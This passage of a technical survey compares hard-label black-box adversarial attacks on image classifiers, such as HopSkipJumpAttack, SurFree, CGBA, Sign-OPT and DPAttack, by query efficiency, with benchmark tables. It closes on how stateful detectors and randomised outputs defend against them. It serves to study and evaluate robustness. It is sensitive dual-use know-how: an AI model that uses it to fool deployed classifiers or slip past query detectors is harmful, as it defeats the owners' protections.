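A single query can miss a direction that would work at another distance, but fully searching every candidate would take many more queries. Once GuidedRay has a workable direction, it refines that direction block by block, as RayS does.

With one photograph and 5,000 queries, GuidedRay succeeded on 81.0% of CIFAR-10 images, 30.4% of CIFAR-100 images and 40.2% of ImageNet images. The best of five other attacks reached 69.5%, 26.1% and 35.5%. GuidedRay's relative lead on CIFAR-10 was larger after 1,000 queries, when it succeeded on 31.3% of images and the best other attack on 14.1%. Both phases of GuidedRay contributed to its success. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the RayS method with random block reversals, the success rate after 5,000 queries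 fell to 69.5% on CIFAR-10 and 23.2% on CIFAR-100.

On ImageNet, the first phase is the main obstacle. Even with 10,000 queries, GuidedRay found a workable direction in only 42.0% of trials. The reported averages imply that successful searches took about 1,100 queries on average, which means many of the failed searches probably had little chance of succeeding even with more. An attack that starts from the photograph avoids this problem because the photograph already has the target label.

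One of the reported figures doesn't fit the others. Yuan and colleagues state that 47.2% of directions from unaltered ImageNet photographs passed the one-query test, yet only 10.1% of such directions reached the target class at any of the 200 distances. The measurements may have treated out-of-range colour values differently.

The ImageNet threshold is also very loose. It allows every colour value to change by up to 0.2, or 51 brightness steps, which permits an L2 distance of up to 78. The targeted L2 attacks in *CGBA* started from a distance of about 85, so a success in this test is more like a good starting image than a finished adversarial image. On two CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist adversarial examples, with a much stricter threshold of 0.03, GuidedRay succeeded on only 5.7% of images after 5,000 queries, compared with 1.3% for the best competing method.

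More photographs of the target class made a larger difference on ImageNet than the choice of attack:

| Target-class photographs | Success after 1,000 queries | Success after 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.6% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 38.1% | 57.9% |
| 5 | 39.8% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 43.3% | 71.4% |
| 30 | 50.9% | 77.4% |

With one photograph, GuidedRay led the best rival by 4.7 percentage points. Giving it two more added 17.7 points after 5,000 queries, but Yuan and colleagues gave the rivals at most one photograph. The results in *CGBA* suggest that attacks starting from a target-class image would also benefit from a larger choice of starting images.

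## Long steps and curved paths in place of a random walk

Even from a good starting image, an attack has to move closer to the original. The random walk tests one random change per query and rarely gets more than a fraction of a percent closer at a time. HopSkipJumpAttack uses a hundred or more queries at one point to find the direction of the adversarial region, then takes one long step. Other attacks follow a curve on which every point is closer to the original than the current image is, or search for the direction in which the boundary is nearest.

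### One iteration of HopSkipJumpAttack

Let d be the distortion, N the number of colour values and t the number of the iteration. In the version by Chen and colleagues, each iteration has four stages:

1. Find the boundary by binary search on the line from the current adversarial image to the original.
2. Apply 100√t tiny random changes to the boundary image, one at a time, and query each result. As described earlier, the labels give an estimate of the direction that leads into the adversarial region, at right angles to the boundary.
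3. Take a step of length d/√t in this direction. If the result isn't adversarial, halve the step until it is.
4. Search for the boundary again on the line to the original. This search is also the first stage of the next iteration.

This example uses the flat-boundary model from earlier sections. The image has 224 × 224 pixels and three color channels, so N is 150,528. The nearest boundary point is at distance 1 from the original, and the fourth iteration begins at a distortion of 40.

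| Stage | Queries | Distortion afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Binary search to the boundary | 26 | 40 |
| 200 tiny changes | 200 | 40 |
| Step of length 40/√4 = 20 | 1 | 44.7 |
| Binary search back to the boundary | 26 | 28.3 |

If the last search is counted toward the next iteration, the estimate takes 200 of the 227 queries, but it is still poor. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-Label Attacks with Transfer-Based Priors* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the average cosine between an estimate of this form and the true direction. For B test changes in a large image, it is close to √(2B/(πN)), which is 0.029 here. The estimate is therefore 88.3° off, though its cosine is eleven times that of a typical random direction.

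A step of 20 along this estimate moves the point only 0.58 deeper into the adversarial region and raises the distortion to 44.7. But the original is only 1 from the boundary, on the other side. The search back toward the original can therefore cover 37% of the line (0.58/1.58) before it reaches the boundary.

On a flat boundary, an inward step of any length succeeds, so the halving matters only where the boundary curves or the adversarial region ends. If steps of 20 and 10 both left a narrow target region, the attack would take a step of 5 and finish the iteration at 35.2 instead of 28.3.

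The step length comes from a theorem about an attacker who knows the exact gradient. With steps of d/t^q and q between ½ and 1, the line to the original gradually becomes perpendicular to the boundary. The theorem guarantees only convergence to a stationary point, which may be a poor local minimum. The attack also uses q = ½, which is just outside the range the theorem covers.

Each estimate uses more queries than the last, so 25,000 queries allow about 49 iterations. In Chen and colleagues' untargeted ImageNet tests, the median distortion was 9.75 after 1,000 queries, 2.30 after 5,000 and 0.84 after 20,000. The random walk's medians in the same tests were 3 to 14 times as high.

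In the flat-boundary model, however, a random walk with ideal step lengths would get from 40 to about 30 with the same 227 queries, so combining labels into one estimate is not much more efficient in principle. The measured gap is probably so large because the ideal step lengths are unknown in a real walk, whereas HopSkipJumpAttack uses a fixed schedule.

The estimate also requires a model that accepts unrounded colour values. In the example, the tiny changes alter a typical value by about 1/5,700 of a brightness step, so rounding the values to save them in an ordinary 8-bit image file would erase the changes.

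### Searching along a circle

*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) describes GeoDA (2020) as one of the first attacks to treat the untargeted boundary as a flat surface. GeoDA estimates the perpendicular to the boundary from many labels, then searches from the original image along that direction for the boundary. With a perfect estimate, this search would lead straight to the nearest boundary point. With the estimate in the example, it finds the boundary at a distance of 34.4, because it doesn't use the information the attack already has about the direction of the current image.

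Searching along a circle makes better use of an imperfect direction. The search stays in the plane that contains the original, the current image and a new direction. If the boundary is flat, it crosses this plane in a straight line, and the point on that line closest to the original is where a perpendicular from the original meets it. By Thales' theorem, this point lies on the circle whose diameter runs from the original to the current image. The attacker can therefore find it by searching along the circle, without knowing the slope of the line.

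*SurFree* (Maho, Furon and Le Merrer, 2020) chooses the plane at random. If the current image is at distance d from the original, a candidate at an angle φ to it, as seen from the original, is at distance d cos φ. SurFree first tries angles of 30°, 20° and 10° to either side. Once it finds an adversarial candidate, it refines the angle by binary search. If all six candidates fail, it drops the direction and slightly reduces the largest angle. Each new direction is perpendicular to up to 100 previous ones. On a flat boundary, trying all the perpendicular directions this way would lead to the point nearest the original.

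SurFree uses no queries to estimate the perpendicular to the boundary. Maho and colleagues observed that the number of queries per estimate hardly affects how fast HopSkipJumpAttack converges, since estimates from fewer queries are less accurate but allow more steps. This is consistent with the flat-boundary model, in which B labels can raise 1/d² by about 2B/(πNh²), where h is the distance to the nearest boundary point. Two estimates from 100 labels each therefore achieve as much as one from 200.

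But the model doesn't support going to zero. At a distortion of 40, the best point on a random circle is only about 0.5% closer on average, and finding it takes several queries. SurFree's strong results seem to depend heavily on how it draws its directions. On ImageNet, its mean distortion after 1,000 queries was 17.20 with independent noise in each pixel, but 10.22 with patterns built from 8 × 8 blocks, with half of the frequencies removed and the rest shaped to resemble the original. When Xu and colleagues ran SurFree without reducing the number of dimensions, it reached 13.82 after 10,000 queries in an untargeted attack on Inception-v4, behind HopSkipJumpAttack at 11.65. However, Maho and colleagues found SurFree ahead for about the first 5,000 queries on the small digit images of MNIST, even with independent noise, which doesn't fit this explanation.

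SurFree is most useful when queries are scarce. In tests on 350 ImageNet images, it brought the distortion below 10 for 44% of them within 500 queries, compared with 32% for QEBA, 25% for GeoDA and 13% for HopSkipJumpAttack. After 10,000 queries, QEBA had the lowest mean distortion, at 2.09 versus 2.72 for SurFree. Maho and colleagues also tried fitting a curve through three boundary points to allow for curvature. This often gave more progress per direction, but the two extra binary searches made the attack slower overall.

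### An adjustable triangle

The Triangle Attack also works in a random plane but does not keep to the circle. The original, the current image and the candidate form a triangle, with an angle β at the original and α at the candidate. By the law of sines, the candidate's distance from the original is

d sin(α + β)/sin α.

*Triangle Attack* shows that the candidate's distance from the original is less than d exactly when β + 2α exceeds 180°. At α = 90° the distance is d cos β, so the candidate lies on SurFree's circle. A larger α puts it inside the circle, where it is closer to the original but less likely to be adversarial. The attack raises α after each success and lowers it by a smaller amount after each failure. It draws its planes from the lowest 10% of frequencies because it works very poorly when applied directly to pixels.

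The attack never tries a β below 11.25°. If the first angle fails on both sides, it abandons the direction after two queries. This saves queries early on but probably also explains why progress soon stops. On a flat boundary, a candidate at 11.25° can be both adversarial and closer only if the nearest boundary point in the plane is more than 5.6° away from the current image. As the distortion falls, random planes rarely meet this condition. *CGBA* reports that the Triangle Attack's median distortion on ResNet-50 was 6.26 after 1,000 queries and had fallen only to 4.73 after 20,000.

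The rule for α can also fail on a curved boundary. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Corrections and the Leveraging of Reinforcement Learning to Enhance Triangle Attack*, describe a case in which only a larger α would give an adversarial image, but the attack lowers α after each failure until the queries run out. They replace the rule with Q-learning, which learns from earlier candidates how to change α, and report similar or better success with half as many queries. As printed, their algorithm gives failed candidates a reward of zero and adversarial ones the negative of their distance, so every failure scores higher than every success, though the working code presumably differs.

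### An estimated direction and a semicircle

CGBA combines an estimated perpendicular with the circular search. It uses 30√t queries for the estimate, then searches a semicircle in the plane that contains the estimate, the original and the current image. It tries points at 45°, 67.5° and so on until one isn't adversarial, then repeatedly halves the arc.

With the 200 labels from the example, the semicircle would give a distortion of 26.1, the lowest possible in this plane. HopSkipJumpAttack's step would give 28.3 and GeoDA's search 34.4.

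The table gives median distortions on ResNet-50 from *CGBA*, which tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and targeted attacks on 1,000 pairs. CGBA-H is the variant for targeted attacks.

| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 queries | Untargeted, 5,000 | Untargeted, 20,000 | Targeted, 1,000 | Targeted, 5,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 | 64.27 | 34.58 | 7.99 |
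| GeoDA | 8.41 | 3.54 | 2.20 | – | – | – |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 | – | – | – |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 | 78.99 | 41.71 | 5.38 |
| CGBA-H | 5.78 | 1.51 | 0.62 | 56.01 | 21.83 | 4.03 |

Much of CGBA's early lead over HopSkipJumpAttack comes from low-frequency noise, since CGBA used a sixteenth of the dimensions and HopSkipJumpAttack used all of them. In a separate untargeted test on 100 images, CGBA's median distortion after 1,000 queries was 5.29 with a sixteenth of the dimensions and 10.49 with nine sixteenths. After 10,000 queries, the medians were much closer, at 0.88 and 1.19, so the semicircle probably accounts for more of the later lead.

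CGBA also did much better than competing attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, possibly because adversarial training makes the boundary flatter.

### Why targeted attacks need shorter arcs

The boundary tends to be more curved and the adversarial region narrower in targeted attacks than in untargeted ones. A long step can pass through the region and out the other side, whereas an untargeted attack still succeeds if a step moves from one wrong class into another.

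This affects each method's assumption about the boundary differently. GeoDA's straight search may miss a narrow target region. HopSkipJumpAttack needs only a locally valid estimate and can halve its step, but then it makes less progress. SurFree assumes that if one point on the circle is adversarial, all points at smaller angles are too, which may be false on a curved boundary. CGBA always finds a boundary point on its semicircle, but that point may be close to the starting point. In the table, CGBA's targeted median was still 78.99 after 1,000 queries, worse than HopSkipJumpAttack's.

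CGBA-H searches from the other end. It tries half the angle between the current image and the estimated perpendicular, then a quarter, and so on until it finds an adversarial image. This image usually lies some way inside the target region. The attack then runs a binary search from there straight toward the original, which can end closer to the original than a search along the semicircle would.

In targeted attacks, CGBA has overtaken HopSkipJumpAttack after 10,000 queries, with a median distortion of 17.26 against 17.68, and is well ahead after 20,000. *CGBA* attributes this to the boundary looking flatter from the original input once the attack has found a close boundary point. Conversely, CGBA-H is slightly ahead in untargeted attacks after 1,000 queries, when the boundary point is still far away.

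### Finding the shortest ray

Ray search keeps only a direction θ and tries to reduce g(θ), the distance from the original input to the boundary in that direction. Unlike a label, this distance changes gradually with θ, so an attacker can estimate its slope.

OPT turns the search direction θ slightly at random, measures the new distance to the decision boundary by binary search, and compares it with the old one. Each comparison takes many queries. In Chen and colleagues' untargeted ImageNet tests, OPT had a median distortion of 13.91 after 5,000 queries, less than half the random walk's. After 20,000 queries, its median was 5.26, about twice the random walk's.

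Sign-OPT needs only one query to compare the distance to the boundary in two directions. It queries the label of the image at the current distance along the new direction. If that image is adversarial, the boundary is closer in the new direction. The attack typically adds up 200 such directions, each with a plus or minus sign set by its comparison, and uses a line search to decide how far to turn.

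When Sign-OPT turns toward this estimate, it stays in a single plane. If CGBA had the same estimate, it would search among the same directions, and on a flat boundary both methods could find the same best point. In practice, CGBA uses fewer queries because it needs only one search along the semicircle, whereas Sign-OPT's line search has to compare several distances.

RayS, the block-by-block search mentioned earlier, limits the L∞ distance and needs no slope. Its search direction contains only +1 and −1 values, and it reverses their signs in smaller and smaller blocks. ADBA, a later attack, reverses two blocks separately and shrinks the distance for both until only one result is still adversarial, which finds the better reversal without measuring either distance exactly.

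### Gradients from surrogate models

Ma and colleagues added surrogate gradients to Sign-OPT in 2025. The attack finds the surrogate's boundary along the current ray, which takes no queries to the attacked model. It then calculates how the difference between the surrogate's scores for the two labels would change if the ray turned. Ma and colleagues prove that this gradient is proportional to the gradient of the distance to the surrogate's boundary along the ray.

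Prior-Sign-OPT treats this hint like another random direction and checks only whether it reduces the distortion. Prior-OPT runs extra binary searches to measure how much the hint reduces the distortion, and weights the hint accordingly.

The main theorems give the expected accuracy of each gradient estimate. For a 299 × 299 image, a surrogate direction improves Prior-OPT's estimate once its cosine to the true gradient exceeds about 0.0015. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.1 helps as much as about 4,200 label queries. Prior-Sign-OPT gives even an excellent surrogate direction no more weight than a random one. With 200 directions on a CIFAR-10 image, adding a perfect surrogate would therefore lower the estimate's average cosine to the true gradient from 0.20 to 0.07.

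Ma and colleagues tested the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and eight networks. The table gives mean distortions on Inception-v4, with two surrogates for each new attack.

| Attack | Untargeted, 2,000 queries | Untargeted, 10,000 | Targeted, 2,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 48.23 | 8.79 | 65.20 | 16.28 |
| Prior-Sign-OPT | 37.10 | 4.20 | 49.37 | 10.77 |
| Prior-OPT | 13.42 | 3.12 | 42.63 | 17.98 |

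Prior-OPT led by a wide margin in untargeted attacks but ended up behind ordinary Sign-OPT in targeted ones. A likely reason is that a ray that reaches the target class on the attacked model can reach a different class on the surrogate. The attack must then choose a substitute target for the surrogate, and the gradient for that substitute may be less relevant.

Prior-OPT's performance also depends on the type of surrogate. In untargeted attacks on a vision transformer, Prior-OPT with only a convolutional surrogate had a mean distortion of 5.20 after 10,000 queries, worse than Sign-OPT's 4.57. Adding a surrogate with transformer layers reduced Prior-OPT's mean distortion to 3.61.

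### Looking ahead before estimating

ARS-OPT, which Xu and colleagues introduced in December 2025, estimates the gradient at a lookahead direction instead of the current one. The lookahead direction is a blend of the current direction and a momentum vector, which accumulates earlier updates. In each iteration, ARS-OPT uses the gradient estimate to update both the current direction and the momentum vector. It scales up the estimate for the momentum vector, because an estimate from a few hundred labels captures only a small part of the true gradient on average. PARS-OPT adds surrogate gradients to this method.

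The main theorem concerns an idealised version of the attack on a smooth, bowl-shaped (convex) function. After T iterations, the gap to the best possible distance shrinks in proportion to 1/T², compared with a proven rate of (ln T)/T for Sign-OPT. The actual distance g(θ) can't be convex, because it depends only on the direction of θ, and a convex function with this property has to be constant. The theorem therefore explains the idea behind the method but doesn't guarantee this speed against a real classifier.

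Xu and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images. In targeted attacks, every method started from the same image for a given target class. The table gives mean distortions after 10,000 queries for untargeted attacks and 20,000 for targeted ones.

| Attack | Inception-v4, untargeted | Inception-v4, targeted | Swin Transformer, untargeted | Swin Transformer, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
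| HopSkipJumpAttack | 11.65 | 19.52 | 10.64 | 12.75 |
| QEBA | 3.66 | 9.25 | 7.02 | 8.91 |
| CGBA-H | 4.10 | 11.56 | 7.81 | 10.83 |
| Sign-OPT | 8.79 | 16.28 | 9.90 | 19.95 |
| ARS-OPT | 9.30 | 12.69 | 7.21 | 6.96 |
| ARS-OPT at low resolution | 3.92 | 7.38 | 3.99 | 3.79 |
| PARS-OPT, two surrogates | 3.05 | 12.32 | 3.23 | 6.90 |

The comparison with Sign-OPT shows the effect of looking ahead most directly. Looking ahead reduced targeted distortion by 65% on the Swin Transformer and by 22% on Inception-v4. In untargeted attacks on Inception-v4, however, ARS-OPT was slightly worse than Sign-OPT from 4,000 queries on. Momentum may help most where ordinary updates make little progress, as seems to be the case for Sign-OPT on the Swin Transformer. Its targeted distortion there fell only from 25.27 to 19.95 between 10,000 and 20,000 queries.

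Drawing the test directions at 56 × 56 resolution helped in all four cases, and on Inception-v4 it helped more than momentum did. The comparison didn't include a low-resolution version of Sign-OPT, so it's unclear how much of the last surrogate-free result depends on momentum.

### Success within a hundred queries

DPAttack, which Liu and colleagues introduced in January 2026, adapts RayS to very small query budgets. It takes its first direction from the original image's mix of coarse and fine patterns. On ResNet-50, the median L∞ distance to the boundary along this direction was 0.069, compared with 0.341 for Gaussian noise and 0.533 for RayS's starting direction.

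The attack then reverses signs in groups that follow this initial pattern. Neighbouring values with the same sign form a unit, and on ImageNet the search never splits a unit. Depending on the block size of the pattern, this leaves about 6,000 to 20,000 units instead of roughly 150,000 separate values. DPAttack compares groups in pairs, as ADBA does, but also stores a successful reversal that ADBA would discard.

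Liu and colleagues prove five theorems. The most important for the search is that grouping by pattern gives, on average, at least as many correct signs as equal splitting after any number of queries. This assumes that the true gradient signs form coherent blocks and that the starting pattern already agrees with them slightly better than chance. They also prove that the starting pattern has this advantage if its frequencies match the ones the classifier is sensitive to.

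The main ImageNet test used 200 images and untargeted attacks with an L∞ limit of 0.05. The table gives ResNet-50 success rates for the version that chooses its block size automatically.

| Query budget | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

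Choosing the block size takes about 15 queries. A version with a fixed size succeeded on 37% of images within 10 queries, but Liu and colleagues picked that size because it had the best average success rate. On an adversarially trained ImageNet model, the two versions succeeded on 48.5% and 50.5% of images within 1,000 queries, only a few points above ADBA's 45.0%.

The ablation suggests that the starting pattern and the grouping depend on each other. On a vision transformer with 500 queries, replacing ADBA's uniform start with the new pattern left the success rate at 75.5%. Changing only the grouping also left it at 75.5%, since a uniform start contains no pattern for the grouping to follow. Making both changes raised it to 85.5%.

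The comparison with HopSkipJumpAttack is less reliable. Liu and colleagues report a 21% success rate for it after 5,000 queries. Chen and colleagues had measured a median L∞ distance of 0.017 with the same budget on the same type of network, so more than half of their images had distances well below 0.05.

### Replacing old distortion with new noise

Every estimated direction contains far more noise than signal, and some of that noise ends up in the image. In the HopSkipJumpAttack example, the step adds 20 units of almost random change. The search back to the boundary then shrinks the whole perturbation by 37%, leaving 25.3 units of old distortion and 12.6 units of new noise. Because these are at right angles, the total distortion is 28.3. Later iterations have to remove both the old distortion and the new noise.

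The semicircle avoids the temporary increase to 44.7 because no point on it is farther from the original than the current image. It still adds noise, and its best point, at a distance of 26.1, contains 17.0 units of old distortion and 19.8 units of new noise. The total is lower than HopSkipJumpAttack's because the semicircle removes more of the old distortion. Ray search also replaces old distortion with new noise when it turns toward a noisy estimate, even though it stores no image between iterations.

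Better estimates reduce this noise, which is why low resolution and surrogate gradients help so much when queries are limited. In Xu and colleagues' targeted tests on Inception-v4, PARS-OPT with two surrogates had a mean distortion of 22.56 after 6,000 queries, compared with 26.37 for low-resolution ARS-OPT. By 10,000 queries, low-resolution ARS-OPT had the lower distortion, at 15.37 compared with 17.23. On the Swin Transformer, it already had the lower distortion after 2,000 queries, so the number of queries after which surrogates stop being the better choice depends on how closely they resemble the attacked model.

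## What the reported query counts show

Most of the results so far come from papers that introduced one of the attacks under comparison, and different papers sometimes rank the same two attacks in opposite orders. In targeted tests on ImageNet, Brunner and colleagues found that their biased Boundary Attack did much better than the plain one, bringing 85% of images below the distortion threshold compared with 33%. Shi and colleagues later ran both attacks in their targeted test of PAR, the patch-removal attack, and the plain attack got closer to the original, with a median distortion of 52.6 compared with 67.7 for the biased one. The means were 51.3 and 70.0, so a few extreme images can't explain the difference.

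### Why the two tests disagree

The tests differ in almost every setting:

| | Brunner and colleagues | Shi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked model | Inception-v3 | A small hybrid of a transformer and a convolutional network |
| Starting image | The closest of the target class, then a binary search | A random one of the target class |
| Sideways and source step | 0.05 and 0.002 | 0.1 and 0.003 |
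| Query budget | 15,000 | Not stated |
| Biases | All three, also tested separately | No surrogate, mask not mentioned |
| Measure | Share of images below 25.89 | Median and mean distortion |

In Shi and colleagues' 25 untargeted comparisons on three datasets, the biased attack had the lower median every time, by 29 to 66%. Their version of the attack therefore worked, and the reversal probably has to do with the targeted setting.

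The missing biases explain only part of the difference. Shi and colleagues ran the biased attack without a surrogate and describe it as using low-frequency noise, so they may also have disabled the regional mask. But low-frequency noise alone raised the success rate from 33% to 57% in Brunner and colleagues' test.

A small budget doesn't explain the reversal either. Shi and colleagues used 1,000 queries in their main untargeted tests and may have done the same here. With 1,000 queries, Brunner and colleagues' plain attack succeeded on 3% of images and their attack with low-frequency noise on 8%, and low-frequency noise was ahead at all six budgets they list. These success rates describe only the easiest images, whereas a median describes a typical one. But the NeurIPS challenge also used medians after 1,000 queries, and there low-frequency noise reduced the distortion from 20.2 to 15.1. On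 those 64 × 64 images, that is a drop in the root-mean-square change per colour value from 0.18 to 0.14. Shi and colleagues' results correspond to almost the same two values in the opposite order, with 0.14 for the plain attack and 0.17 with low-frequency noise.

The starting image can reverse the ranking of two attacks. In their earlier tests of CAB, Shi and colleagues gave every attack 300 queries and started from adversarial images made with one of several models. The plain attack had a lower median than the biased one in all eight tests where the starting image was made with the attacked model, but the biased attack had the lower median in all 24 tests where it was made with a different model. Starting images made with the attacked model were much closer to the originals, and smooth noise may be poorly suited to refining a small, detailed change. These tests do not show that starting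 from a random photograph of the target class favours the plain attack.

Long steps are another possible cause. At the starting distortion of 152, a sideways step of 0.1 changes a typical colour value by about 10 brightness levels. Smooth noise of that strength is more likely to change the label than independent noise, which is the reason for using it. A label change does no harm in an untargeted attack, but it can take a targeted attack out of the narrow target region. Long, smooth steps could therefore help untargeted attacks and hurt targeted ones. Brunner and colleagues used half that sideways step and shortened it after failures. Neither paper tests this explanation. Testing it would require running both attacks on the same targeted pairs with shorter steps.

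How the code was adapted could also matter. Brunner and colleagues set the frequency of their smooth noise to 5 for 64 × 64 images. In Brunner's later tests on larger images, a frequency of 32 worked well, while 8 did worse than independent noise. Shi and colleagues don't report the frequency they used, and the README for the published code, *Patch-wise Adversarial Removal* by shiyuchengTJU, describes only PAR. The good untargeted results make a badly chosen frequency less likely to be the sole cause.

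### Means, medians and thresholds

Even under identical conditions, which of two attacks looks better can depend on the choice of statistic. An attack can fail completely on almost half of the images without raising its median. On a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet-21k, Shi and colleagues measured a lower median distortion for CAB than for the biased Boundary Attack (2.36 versus 3.69), but a higher mean (10.55 versus 6.42). CAB was better on a typical image but left some images with very large distortions.

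Attacks with similar mean distortions can have very different success rates when success depends on a distortion threshold. In targeted tests on Inception-v3, Li and colleagues measured a mean distortion of 20.3 for the biased attack and 19.8 for QEBA, the low-dimensional version of HopSkipJumpAttack. With success defined as a distortion below 16.4, the biased attack succeeded on 57% of images and QEBA on only 27%. The biased attack's mean was still slightly higher, so it must have produced larger distortions than QEBA on some of the other images. QEBA's success rate might have been very different at a threshold of 25.89.

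Averaging over models can hide as much variation as averaging over images. Duwe compared attacks by the area under the curve of distortion against queries. Dividing this area by the 30,000 queries gives the average distortion during the attack. Across seven ImageNet networks, CGBA-H had the worst average, 10.1, compared with 4.9 for DACES. But CGBA-H was the best attack on VGG-16 and on the vision transformer. On the vision transformer, its average was 3.4, compared with 7.1 for DACES. Someone who used the overall ranking to choose an attack for testing a vision transformer would therefore choose the wrong one.

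### Two attacks that swap places

The query budget can also change a ranking, though not always in the same direction. Li and colleagues ran targeted attacks of 20,000 queries with QEBA and with SurFree, which searches along circles. The table gives the mean distortion after the last query and its average over the whole attack, which is calculated from the area under their curves.

| Network | QEBA, average over the attack | SurFree, average over the attack | QEBA, at the end | SurFree, at the end |
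|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 21.5 | 28.2 | 11.35 | 6.58 |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1 | 30.4 | 12.07 | 8.45 |
| Inception-v3 | 35.5 | 40.5 | 19.81 | 14.08 |

On all three networks, QEBA had lower average distortion than SurFree but higher final distortion. The curves must therefore have crossed, with QEBA ahead earlier in the attack and SurFree ahead at the end. A comparison that stopped before the crossing would have favored QEBA. Li and colleagues attribute QEBA's pattern to its search in fewer dimensions.

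In Maho and colleagues' untargeted tests, the same two attacks showed the opposite pattern. SurFree had the lower distortion after 500 queries, and QEBA had the lower distortion after 10,000. Neither attack is therefore always faster early on, and a result from untargeted attacks may not apply to targeted ones.

The saving in queries also depends on the success rate at which the attacks are compared. Brunner and colleagues ran the plain attack and the attack with all three biases on the same 1,000 images. The biased attack reached a 10% success rate with 1,000 queries, while the plain attack needed 2,500, or 2.5 times as many. To reach 29%, the biased attack needed 2,500 queries and the plain attack needed roughly 12,500 (by interpolation), or five times as many.

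*Performance Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) reports similar contradictions between settings and proposes comparing attacks over a range of values instead of at a single point. Full curves would show where the results of two attacks cross, but they can't correct for different starting images or badly chosen settings.

### Rounding and default settings

Rounding images before each query can make a good attack look bad. HopSkipJumpAttack is an example, because it estimates a direction from changes far smaller than one brightness step. In the PAR and CAB experiments, Shi and colleagues rounded every image before submitting it, as saving it to an ordinary file would do. After 1,000 queries on ResNet-101, the median distortion was 35.1 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 16.3 for the plain Boundary Attack. Chen and colleagues had found the opposite order on a similar network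 with the same number of queries, with medians of 9.75 for HopSkipJumpAttack and 36.9 for the Boundary Attack.

Li and colleagues provide further evidence that rounding can cause such a reversal. They ran targeted attacks with up to 50,000 queries on CIFAR-10 models with different defences. One defence reduced the bit depth by rounding colour values to fewer levels. The table gives the mean L2 distortion on 100 images.

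| Attack | No defence | Reduced bit depth | JPEG compression | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJumpAttack | 0.27 | 6.19 | 5.16 | 2.63 |
| QEBA | 0.76 | 2.81 | 2.45 | 2.32 |
| Biased Boundary Attack | 0.54 | 1.29 | 2.70 | 2.51 |
| Evolutionary attack | 0.55 | 1.05 | 2.23 | 2.94 |
| AHA | 0.32 | 1.02 | 2.22 | 1.88 |

HopSkipJumpAttack was the best attack on the undefended model but the worst once the model reduced the bit depth. The three attacks that take larger random steps were affected much less. This defence rounds more coarsely than an ordinary image file, so the effect may have been smaller in Shi and colleagues' tests. Testing defences with only one attack can be misleading. With HopSkipJumpAttack alone, reducing the bit depth seems to protect the model better than adversarial training does. QEBA gives the same order by a smaller margin, but the other three attacks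 give the opposite order.

Researchers usually run competing attacks with the published code and its default settings, which may suit a different task. When Brunner and colleagues ran OPT, the early ray-search attack, this way, it succeeded on only 7% of their images within 15,000 queries. The plain Boundary Attack succeeded on far more, although OPT had been the more efficient of the two in the paper that introduced it.

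Published results can also be hard to reproduce with the original code. *CGBA* reports a median distortion of 5.78 after 1,000 queries and 1.51 after 5,000 for untargeted CGBA-H attacks on ResNet-50. In Duwe's tests, CGBA-H's average distortion on ResNet-50 was 12.6 over 30,000 queries. That average is too high to be consistent with the published medians unless the attack failed on many images or ran under different conditions.

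Query counts also don't measure running time. With 30,000 queries per image on ImageNet, DACES took 25 seconds and the older evolutionary attack took 300 seconds. DACES can submit many candidates at once, whereas the older attack needs each answer before choosing the next image.

A researcher who only wants to know how robust a model is can run several attacks and keep the smallest distortion found for each image. Duwe calculated the result for five attacks. The average distortion was 1.44, compared with 2.26 when DACES was left out. Each added attack can only bring the estimate closer to the true distance to the boundary, but its queries add to the total.

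### What the queries look like to a defender

The similarity of the queries matters as much to a model's owner as their number. In the earlier random-walk example, one sideways step at a distortion of 50 changes a typical colour value by slightly more than one brightness level. At a distortion of 5, the change is about an eighth of a level, so two consecutive queries would be almost identical after rounding. PAR changes one patch at a time, and even its largest patches cover only a sixteenth of the image. Most query-efficient methods still send long runs of related images.

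Query counts also weight all queries equally, but Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025) point out in *Rewriting the Budget* that some queries can cost an attacker more than others.

Stateful detectors, including Blacklight and the 2026 system by Lee and colleagues, check for runs of similar queries. They can be effective against attacks that take small steps, but their effectiveness depends on how they measure similarity. Lee and colleagues note that some label-only attacks get past Blacklight, and Liu and colleagues' January 2026 attack also did.

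In boundary detection, as Lee and colleagues describe it, the defender examines the model's class scores instead of comparing images. Two nearly equal top scores indicate that a query is close to the decision boundary, and an account that sends many such queries becomes suspicious. The defender can use the scores because only the attacker is limited to labels.

Lee and colleagues object that an attacker who reaches the boundary is probably already close to success. This is a serious problem if the attack starts from the original image and crosses the boundary only at the end. It is less serious for a targeted Boundary Attack, which typically reaches the boundary in about ten queries, while the image still looks like the starting photograph. The attack then makes thousands of queries near the boundary before the image resembles the original. In the earlier HopSkipJumpAttack example, 200 of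 the 227 queries in one iteration tested tiny changes to a single boundary image. A detector would have many chances to react in time, although harmless images with ambiguous classifications could cause false alarms.

### Answers that vary at random

A defender can also make the labels less informative, for example by adding fresh random noise to every input before classifying it. The noise almost never changes the label of an image far from the decision boundary, but an image close to the boundary can receive a different label each time it is queried. The attack can then no longer rely on a single query to accept or reject a move.

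In the flat-boundary model, at a distortion of 50, the useful part of a sideways step, at right angles to the boundary, is typically about 0.0048. If the defender adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 (about 2.5 brightness steps) to each colour value, the noise at right angles to the boundary also has a standard deviation of 0.01, about twice the useful part of the step. An image 0.0048 inside the adversarial region is then classified as adversarial only 68% of the time. A majority vote over 25 repeated queries would be right about 98% of the time, but would take 25 times as many queries.

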